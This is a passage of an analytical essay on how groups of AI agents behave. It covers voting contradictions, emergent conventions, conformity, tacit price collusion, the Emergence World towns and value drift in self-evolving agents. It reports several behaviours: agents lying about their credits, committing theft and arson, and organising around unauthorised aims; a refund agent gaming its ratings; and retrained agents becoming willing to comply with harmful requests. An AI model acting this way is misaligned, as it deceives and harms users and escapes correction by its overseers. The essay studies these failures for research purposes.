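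Critics also worry that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance conflicting rights, and that a fair procedure could allow people to shut down an AI that has rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. An off-switch would make an attack riskier for the AI, even if the switch worked only some of the time. But people could use the same switch to attack first, so peaceful AIs would have reason to fear it unless the law strictly limited who could use it and on what evidence.

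## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

The pharmacies' agents each placed a sensible order, but 150 pharmacies still ended up with no medicine. Testing agents one at a time and certifying them as lawful would not have prevented this. Such tests protect people only if a group behaves well whenever each of its members does.

Even very simple programs that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. Baronchelli recounts that in 2011 two booksellers on Amazon priced an out-of-print biology textbook with programs that tracked each other, until the book was on sale for $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. Two rules that look harmless separately can have this effect. One program might always charge 1% less than its rival to win the sale, while the other always charges 30% more because its owner has better reviews. Each round of updates would then multiply both prices by about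 1.29, so a $35 book would pass $20 million in the 53rd round.

Anyone who sees that price knows that something has gone wrong. Group failures are harder to notice when the result looks reasonable.

### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose a panel of three agents decides refund claims in the camera marketplace. A refund is due only if the camera was broken on arrival and the buyer complained within ten days. The agents read the same evidence and honestly disagree about what it shows.

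| | Was the camera broken? | Did the buyer complain in time? | Is a refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three agents answers consistently, but the panel's majority votes contradict each other. A majority accepts each condition for a refund, yet a majority refuses the refund. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An inspector who examined the agents separately would find nothing wrong.

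The marketplace could avoid the contradiction by having the panel vote only on the two facts and working out the refund from the results, or by having it vote only on the refund. The buyer gets her money under the first method and nothing under the second, so whoever chooses the method decides her case.

The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right about each fact 80% of the time, and the agents err independently. When a refund is due, a panel that votes on the facts grants it 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a panel that votes on the refund. When one of the two conditions fails, voting on the refund does slightly better, correctly refusing 93% of the time compared with 91%.

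Voting on the facts can also reward dishonesty. Agent B believes that the complaint came too late and that no refund is due. If it cares about the outcome, it can get the claim refused by falsely voting that the camera wasn't broken.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting rule can't remove the problem in general. If a procedure treats all voters alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, then for some sets of votes it will give contradictory answers or leave a question open. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group that wants consistent views must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This is one of their reasons for treating a well-organised group as an agent in its own right.

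In an October 2026 conversation with Franklin and Rachman about swarms of AI agents (*Q&A*, 2026), List gave three conditions for a group to be an agent: it represents its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue them. By this standard, a corporation is an agent and a crowd moving through a square is not. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 arguably met all three conditions, since a study by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that they had organised themselves around unauthorised aims (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

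List sees corporations as a template for handling groups of AI agents. A court can make a company pay for a harm even when no employee is individually to blame. He leaves open how to sanction an AI system, which may have no assets to take.

Groups can also do better than their members. List described a study from the 1990s in which the social-choice theorist Nicholas Miller added an imaginary student to the results of real multiple-choice exams. This student always gave the most common answer in the class, and scored much better on average than the real students.

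Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and errs independently. A majority of 101 agents that are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time, and its wrong answers look certain because the vote is unanimous.

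### Conventions that no agent seemed to prefer

Agents that interact influence one another, which weakens the independence that Condorcet's theorem needs. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how this influence produces shared customs, using groups of 24 language-model agents that played a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

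The researchers tried four models, and with each one the whole group ended up using a single letter. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, although all the letters were equally useful. This was partly because two of the models favoured certain letters from the start. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents also settled on some letters more often, even though these agents had shown no significant preference at the start.

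A version with only two letters, Q and M, helps to explain this. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier games showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. After one game, agents nearly always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it hadn't, and they did so almost equally often whichever letter they had chosen.

The agents treated Q and M differently after two failures in a row. An agent that had just played Q and met M switched to M 85% of the time, but an agent that had just played M and met Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. By their third game, agents chose M about 56% of the time. Each extra choice of M made the next agent more likely to meet M and switch to it, so the group usually settled on M.

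The individual agents were therefore biased, but only in how they reacted to particular histories. A tester who asked each agent for its favourite letter would have missed this. The tester could look for it by giving agents invented histories, but there are too many to try them all. An agent that remembers five games has 1,024 possible histories with two letters, and 10 billion with ten.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then let groups settle on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. With AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added. If a marketplace moved its agents to a new model, a single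 stubborn agent might therefore be able to overturn a custom that had seemed secure.

Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may only be repeating what they learned about such games in training. In their test, a model given a description of the game identified it as a coordination game and predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

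*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. When asked, the models also answered that they were playing against one opponent, not a population. The reply adds that agents following a script would have ignored the stubborn minority. This is a good defence of the findings about bias and minorities. It does less to show that the agreement itself is surprising, since repeating a letter that worked is an obvious strategy in a game that rewards matching.

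The same thing happens when agents choose between meaningful words instead of arbitrary letters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how models chose between pairs of words and used the results to simulate populations of many sizes. Interaction strengthened some preferences, created new ones, and reversed others. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

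Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. A tendency that looks slight in a trial with ten agents might therefore become a certainty when an operator runs ten thousand.

The outcome can also depend on which agents interact. Large Llama populations often failed to agree on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that they could agree in some networks where each agent had lasting neighbours, but never when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours. A platform's designer may therefore influence its customs just by deciding which agents deal with each other.

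### Following the majority

The naming game rewards agents for matching, but agents may follow one another without any reward. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using groups of 50 agents and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as pro- and anti-immigration. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing.

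For nearly all of the nine models and the 100 pairs, one formula gave a good estimate of the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number *h* measures the model's own leaning, and *β* measures how strongly the majority influences the model. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

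Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the others are evenly split, an agent picks the opinion it leans towards about 60% of the time. When all the others disagree, it does so less than 3% of the time. A large group that starts out unanimously holding the opposite opinion will therefore get stuck, with roughly 97% of its members supporting a position that most of them would not choose if the others were evenly split.

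A group can escape if its members' preference is strong enough. In an evenly split group, they have to pick their preferred opinion about 74% of the time when *β* is 2, and about 93% of the time when *β* is 3. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely, so groups of them may be easier to trap.

The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. When they temporarily added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group changed its position on gender self-identification and kept the new position after the stubborn agents left. Some groups needed fewer than 10% stubborn agents to change position. But on renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents could not change a group's position permanently.

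De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes misaligned, but they mean only that a group has settled on an option that goes against its own leaning. Some of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer, and people disagree deeply about many of the others. The agents saw no arguments or evidence, so they had little besides the majority's choice to guide them. Agents that can check the facts may be harder to sway.

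Some real tasks resemble the experiment, such as reviewing a paper after seeing what earlier reviewers decided. Törnberg's rule that reviewers record their verdicts before seeing the others' would prevent this kind of pressure.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also harm outsiders by serving their own operators well. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs tried different prices and gradually favoured those that earned more profit. As Baronchelli recounts, they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other.

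In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language-model agents that were not told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that, to find the cause, Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point. The agent then set significantly higher prices. The agents apparently avoided price cuts partly because they expected their rivals to retaliate.

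Suppose the agents of two camera dealers each earn 100 a week if both keep their prices high, and 60 if both compete. An agent that undercuts the other earns 150 for one week, after which both compete for good. Let *δ* be the value an agent places on a unit of next week's profit compared with a unit of this week's. Keeping the price high is worth 100/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 150 + 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it high is at least as good if *δ* is at least 5/9 (about 0.56). The agents can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, as long as each expects retaliation and cares enough about future profit.

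If the rival takes two weeks to notice a price cut, the threshold rises to about 0.75. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when an agent is impatient or can't easily see what its rivals charge. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profits over a longer or shorter period.

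| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The predictions held, and tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement) was fragile. With five sellers, prices were only slightly above the competitive level, and most online marketplaces have more than five. The danger is probably greatest where a few similar firms dominate, or where a merger gives rival agents the same objectives and data.

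However, differences between agents do not always keep prices down. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so prices stayed almost as high as between evenly matched models. Pairing a language-model agent with an older kind of learning program worked much better. The two did not coordinate for long, and prices stayed 2 to 8% above the competitive level. A regulator who wants diversity among agents therefore has to check whether it makes coordination harder.

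Every agent in these markets behaves well by the usual standards. It pursues the profit its operator asked for and doesn't lie or make deals with competitors. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between firms, so even an agent that follows the law might keep its prices high in this way. The cartel in the camera marketplace is easier to condemn because its members punish price-cutters with false ratings.

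Instructions can help prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded when told to avoid it. But an operator that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction unless it faces a penalty.

Platforms may be involved as well as sellers. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of the agents that shop for buyers. This harms the buyers, even though the platform and sellers never agreed to do it.

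### Five towns with the same rules

All these experiments have agents make one narrow choice repeatedly. The agents in Emergence World had a town with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools, including tools for writing blogs, paying one another, punching, stealing and burning down buildings. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town, identical except for the models, with ten agents in each for 15 days.

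The agents had to earn credits to buy energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died. They began with a five-article constitution, which they could change if 70% of all the agents voted for a proposal. They could also vote to redistribute credits, approve new tools, and create or delete agents. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding.

The company's own account of the results counts successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes.

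| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

In the Grok world, agents began chains of retaliation on the first day. Within 90 minutes, one agent had punched another and been punched back, and a third had stolen credits. In the Gemini world, the agents wrote a lot and formed many relationships, but crime kept rising until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days.

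All ten agents in the Claude world survived, and they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. This seems to support the view that good agents make a good society, but 98% of the votes were in favour, so there was little opposition.

The Claude world had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues used another model to flag possible deception and checked its findings against the record of payments. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world. In almost all of them, an agent that had credits told others it had none and would soon shut down, and asked for help. The other three worlds with confirmed cases had between 4 and 12 each.

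### Claude agents in mixed company

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 violations, fewer than the 352 crimes in the company's account. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237.

The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions. All three were Kade's, and all came after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Lovely wrote a statistical study of aggression in the town and built a monument to the agents that had died.

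Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The company goes further in its account, suggesting that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Kade's three violations, all in one feud, are weak evidence of that. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world, but at its rate in the mixed world, it would have committed only about 1.3. If each action carried the same small risk, it would have had about a one in four chance of committing none. The other nine agents in the Claude world committed no crimes either, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But Kade was retaliating against an agent that had attacked it, and there is no sign that it came to regard theft as normal.

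The Claude agents also seem to have become more honest. None of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed world came from them. Two agents are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't fit the simple view that well-behaved agents behave worse when mixed with badly behaved ones.

Grok agents changed much more. About 4.6% of their actions were violations when they lived only with one another, compared with 0.4% in the mixed world. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, or at least given them less to retaliate against. If so, testing an agent alone or in one group doesn't prove how safe or dangerous it will be in other settings.

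Some of the difference between the worlds may come from which model got which role. The roles differed in how much they encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator", for example, had instructions to manufacture conflict and to use physical confrontations. Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok world but only three in the mixed world.

### What kind of government the towns tested

The towns' rules were also less clear than a list of prohibitions suggests. The agents' instructions named punching as one way to gain influence, which every agent needed, and then called physical violence criminal. They also urged agents to act rather than talk. An agent that punched another was therefore following a suggestion as well as breaking a rule. This made avoiding violence harder than obeying a clear rule, and models that punched may do better under clearer instructions.

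Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcomes, but they published detailed figures for only one representative run of each world. Those figures could have differed in another run, since a single feud can change them a lot in a town of ten agents. To limit costs, they also used small or inexpensive models, which newer ones have since replaced. The results are therefore weak evidence about which company's agents are safest today.

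Emergence World tested whether agents could govern themselves. Its most important limit as evidence about human government is that no person had authority in any of the towns. An AI administrator carried out whatever the agents voted for, and nobody could overrule a vote, stop an arsonist or compensate a victim. To test government by people, researchers would have to rerun the mixed town with a person who could hear Kade's complaint and stop Flora before it burned the library a second time.

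## Do the values and norms of agents drift over time?

Emergence World ran for 15 days, but a marketplace may keep its agents running for years. A group of agents that passes every test at the start could later drift from what people authorised, and people could not predict this from its early results.

Suppose that selling agents in the camera marketplace mentioned a camera's defects in 95% of listings in January but only 76% in June. The drop could have happened in at least four ways, and an inspector would need a different test for each.

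| Route | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | An operator trained its agents on their own best-selling listings, few of which mentioned defects | Test the old and new models with empty memories |
| Memory | Agents kept notes on which listings sold quickly | Test the same model with and without its notes |
| Imitation | Agents copied the listings around them | Test the same agent alone and in the group |
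| Replacement | Operators switched to agents that had never mentioned many defects | Compare the list of members in January and June |

### The self-evolution trilemma

The broadest claim about drift concerns retraining. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that no agent society can simultaneously keep improving itself, be completely isolated from people, and stay as safe as it was at the start. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. Developers have reasons to want all three, since human feedback is slow and expensive.

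The argument begins by defining safety as closeness to a human standard. Imagine a list of every text an agent could produce, with the probability that an ideally safe agent would produce it. Nobody could write this list, but it gives the mathematics something to compare the group with. Let *R*(*z*) be the probability of text *z* on the list, and *P*(*z*) the probability that the group produces it. The group's distance from the standard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all texts:

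*D* = Σ *R*(*z*) ln[*R*(*z*)/*P*(*z*)]

The divergence is zero when the group matches the standard exactly, and it grows as the group less often produces texts that are common under the standard. Suppose every text is either harmless or harmful, and the standard is 99% harmless. The divergence is about 0.07 if 90% of the group's texts are harmless, and about 0.64 if 50% are.

In each round, the group produces a set of texts, may discard some by its own criteria, and trains every agent on the rest. The group is isolated if human values have no further influence on this process after the start. Someone who knew the agents' current state could then predict their next state no better by also knowing the human standard.

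Wang and colleagues then apply a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *I*ₜ is the amount of information about the human standard that the agents contain in round *t*, then

*I*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *I*ₜ

An isolated group of agents can't gain any information about human values that its members didn't already have.

The last step explains how the group could lose habits it already has. If an agent does something with probability *p*, the chance that it never does so in *N* samples is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose an agent warns the buyer that the maker has recalled the camera's battery in one sale out of 1,000. A training set of 1,000 sales then has a 37% chance of containing no warning. Wang and colleagues assume that conduct becomes less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the training data. If the probability of a warning falls to one in 2,000, the next set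 has a 61% chance of containing none, so the habit will probably weaken further. A more common habit, which appears in one sale out of 100, has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from a set of the same size.

As rare safe behaviors disappear, either harmful ones replace them or the group keeps only a few safe ones. The divergence grows in both cases.

### What the theorem leaves open

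The data processing inequality implies that information about human values can't grow, but not that it must shrink. It could stay the same indefinitely if, for example, the agents got better at pricing cameras and otherwise behaved as before. To derive the decay, Wang and colleagues also assume that some safe conduct has already become about as rare as one case per training set, and that conduct missing from the data becomes less likely. Their formal conclusion is therefore that isolated groups "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the impossibility they announce.

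The assumption about missing conduct is plausible, but sampling can also make a habit more common. In the battery example, the training set has a 26% chance of containing two or more warnings, which would make warnings more frequent. If agents reproduced the frequencies in their data, these gains and losses would cancel out on average. Rare conduct would still tend to vanish eventually, including harmful conduct such as defrauding one buyer in 1,000, because a habit that reaches zero can't come back. Sampling by itself makes a group more uniform, which is dangerous only if the lost habits protected someone.

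Divergence is also an odd measure of safety, because it penalises a loss of variety as well as harm. Suppose an ideally safe agent would settle half of complaints with a refund and half with a replacement. A group that gives refunds 99% of the time and replacements 1% has a divergence of about 1.6. A group that cheats half of its buyers, and gives the rest refunds and replacements equally often, has a divergence of only about 0.7.

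Information about what people want also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because a group that always did the exact opposite would still contain all of that information.

The theorem assumes that the agents are isolated, so it doesn't cover many ordinary arrangements. If people regularly correct the agents, new information about human values keeps coming in. A fixed set of rules also breaks the isolation if people wrote it and the agents can't change it. For example, a program that rejects forbidden texts applies the same human standard in every round. Wang and colleagues accept this, since their proposed remedies include outside checks. The trilemma is therefore an argument against sealing off a group that trains itself, but it doesn't show that every agent society must drift.

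A simpler argument against isolation is that human norms change too, as Hadfield points out. An isolated group of agents that perfectly preserved the norms of 2026 would still not match people's norms in 2036.

### Measuring the effects of retraining

Wang and colleagues tested their claim with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over 20 rounds. In one system, a questioner agent set problems for a solver agent, and both learned from the results. In another, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then used an automated attack to try to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

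The retrained agents' average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. They also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The agents with memories lost their resistance to attacks more slowly, but their truthfulness declined faster.

The attack already worked well in the first round, with a score of 3.6, so the results show a weak defence getting weaker. The experiment also had no comparison group that received human correction, so the decline might have come from isolation or from training that rewarded only solving problems.

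*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second explanation. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. One method the researchers studied was Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models they tested became less safe after training themselves. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but it gave the models little reason to keep refusing harmful requests.

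They also tested an agent that had taught itself to use a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. Before this training, it avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions. Afterwards, it clicked on the phishing sites and carried out the instructions.

A system retrained without outside help can stagnate without getting worse. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system that learned only from its own conclusions stayed at nearly the same accuracy. With an independent check on its conclusions, it reached about 99%. The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show what would happen to values.

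### Harmless memories, harmful conduct

An agent can become less safe even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. Without these notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

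Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with seven models and looked for its cause. Their agents completed harmless tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated home, then received harmful requests along with notes from the earlier tasks. Longer prompts can distract a model, so the researchers also tested replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web requests the agents carried out.

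| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes caused most of the increase. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely explain when to refuse. For example, a note on lighting a stove is harmless in most tasks but becomes harmful when somebody asks the agent to start a fire. Agents that consulted more notes at a time also behaved less safely, even though each note was harmless on its own.

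In the longest test by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's poor safety at the outset was a bigger problem than slow drift. They ran an agent based on Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 52% to just over 55%, an increase of only about 20 of the 657 test cases, although it never returned to its starting level.

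Memory can also change an agent abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it got much worse. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. With only ten test requests, one different answer changes the result by ten percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The logs are better evidence because they identify the event that caused the decline.

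This agent was not isolated, and it drifted because of the feedback it received. The simulated customer gained from the refund, but nobody who paid for it could rate the agent. Contact with people therefore prevents drift only if the feedback represents everyone the agent affects.

The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand to test how much misleading experience could change an agent's behavior. In one set, a medical agent remembered earlier patients giving good ratings for calm reassurance, and it then told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Several leading models chose actions that harmed users or their own operators in more than 60% of the cases, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers chose the memories, the results don't show how often agents will acquire such memories through experience.

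### Tools and procedures

Self-evolving agents can also write tools for later use. In 25 tests by Shao and colleagues, agents first did an ordinary task, such as extracting the files from an archive, and then a similar one with a hidden security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool they had written was insecure or because they used it without the necessary checks. The tests didn't measure whether this got worse over time, so they are better evidence of carelessness than of drift, although a carelessly written tool can stay in use long after the task it was written for.

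The test of working procedures did measure a change. A program revised a coding agent's procedure 20 times to improve its results on ordinary problems. In the final version, the agent wrote three answers and then combined them or chose between them. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that combined or chose answers favoured detailed ones, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The underlying model stayed the same, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

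### The AI Village

In the AI Village, agents' memory can be observed outside a controlled experiment. AI Digest, a research initiative that follows AI capabilities, started the village with four agents that ran for two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich (2026) described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents share goals such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty, and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

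After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Kozobarich observed that agents tend to keep their conclusions through this process but leave out the doubts attached to them. In the camera marketplace, a note that a dealer "seems reliable, but I checked only two sales" might become "reliable dealer" after a few summaries. Other agents could then copy the note and act on it.

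The Village agents try to compensate by writing a lot down, including handoff notes and onboarding guides. But they don't direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they have already recorded. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artefacts for their successors. Information lasted there when later agents read and reworked the artefacts, while unread artefacts contributed little.

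Her account is one observer's description of a project whose goals and membership kept changing, so it can't establish what caused any particular change. But it suggests that norms can disappear without anyone rejecting them. For example, a rule against sharing customers' addresses will not last if it exists only in a guide that new agents never open.

### Do agents change one another's minds?

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, agents followed the majority without seeing any arguments. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) studies whether agents abandon assigned views during a longer discussion.

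In one experiment, ten agents running on the same model discussed government subsidies for electric cars as a group. Each had been told to be firmly for or against the subsidies. The agents made statements to the group for 20 rounds and answered the same six survey questions after each round. In a control condition, they answered the questions without discussion.

In all five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed divided, and the GPT-4.1 agents that supported subsidies became more extreme. Their average position moved from 0.67 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is the strongest support.

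Another part of the experiment shows why the control matters. When Claude Opus 5 agents started with a mixture of weaker opinions, the spread of opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 during the discussion. It also fell, to 0.14, when the agents only answered the survey repeatedly, without any discussion, so the drop during discussion is not evidence of peer pressure.

The experiment covered two economic issues, with only three to five runs for each model and condition. It measured opinions, and an agent that changes its opinion after hearing good arguments may be behaving sensibly. But an operator's instructions are assigned positions too, so an agent told to mention every defect might leave out small scratches after sellers argue that they don't count.

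### Few agents drift, but the population is distorted

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed a much larger group of 1,238 agents, each based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries. Each agent had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which put more weight on personal freedom. The agents had about six conversations each on subjects such as remote work and the retirement age, and kept a memory of them. Another model assessed the values they expressed.

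Few agents changed between their first two conversations and their conversations as a whole. Between 1.9% and 6.4% drifted by the stricter of two measures, depending on the model, and between 0.8% and 2.4% by the more lenient one. Yet the population ended up with values quite different from those the researchers had assigned.

| | Moderate on both scales | Traditional with survival values | Agents that drifted (strict measure) |
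|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at the start | 19.8% | 10.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 37.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.6% | 39.2% | 6.4% |

Drift can't explain most of this gap. With Gemma, the share of traditional agents with survival values grew by 28.9 percentage points. Even if every agent that drifted had moved into that group, they would account for only 6.4 of those points. Drift could also explain less than a quarter of the gap for the other two models. Fewer than half of the agents clearly expressed their assigned values even in their first two conversations, so most of the distortion was there from the beginning.

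The percentages depend on another model's judgement of what an agent values, so Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate. Their result still means that an operator that compares its agents with its original instructions may find a large gap and blame months of interaction, when the agents never followed those instructions. To measure drift, the operator has to record how the agents behave when they start.

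### How much of Moltbook came from people

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Its agents soon appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Wang and colleagues describe Moltbook as a closed community without human intervention, and they present such episodes as evidence for their theory. In one episode, an agent started a thread about destroying human civilisation, and later agents added details to the plan instead of objecting.

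People were heavily involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates how heavily from the timing of each account's posts. Agents on OpenClaw, the software behind the platform, normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. When a person tells the agent to post, the timing becomes less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts by the average time, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

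Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently working together, wrote 32% of all comments.

A security breach that closed Moltbook for about 44 hours provided a check on the method, because operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular accounts had more attentive operators, they should have come back sooner. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

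Posting times are still only indirect evidence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts on schedule every four hours could therefore still be publishing its operator's opinions. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that some of the content may come from people pretending to be agents.

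Moltbook is weak evidence for the trilemma because it wasn't isolated, and Wang and colleagues don't show that its agents retrained on one another's posts. Norms also had few opportunities to spread through conversation, since 93.8% of comments replied to posts rather than to other comments. The thread about destroying civilisation may show that agents play along with a dangerous theme, but a single thread can't show that they had become more willing to do so.

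### When the members change

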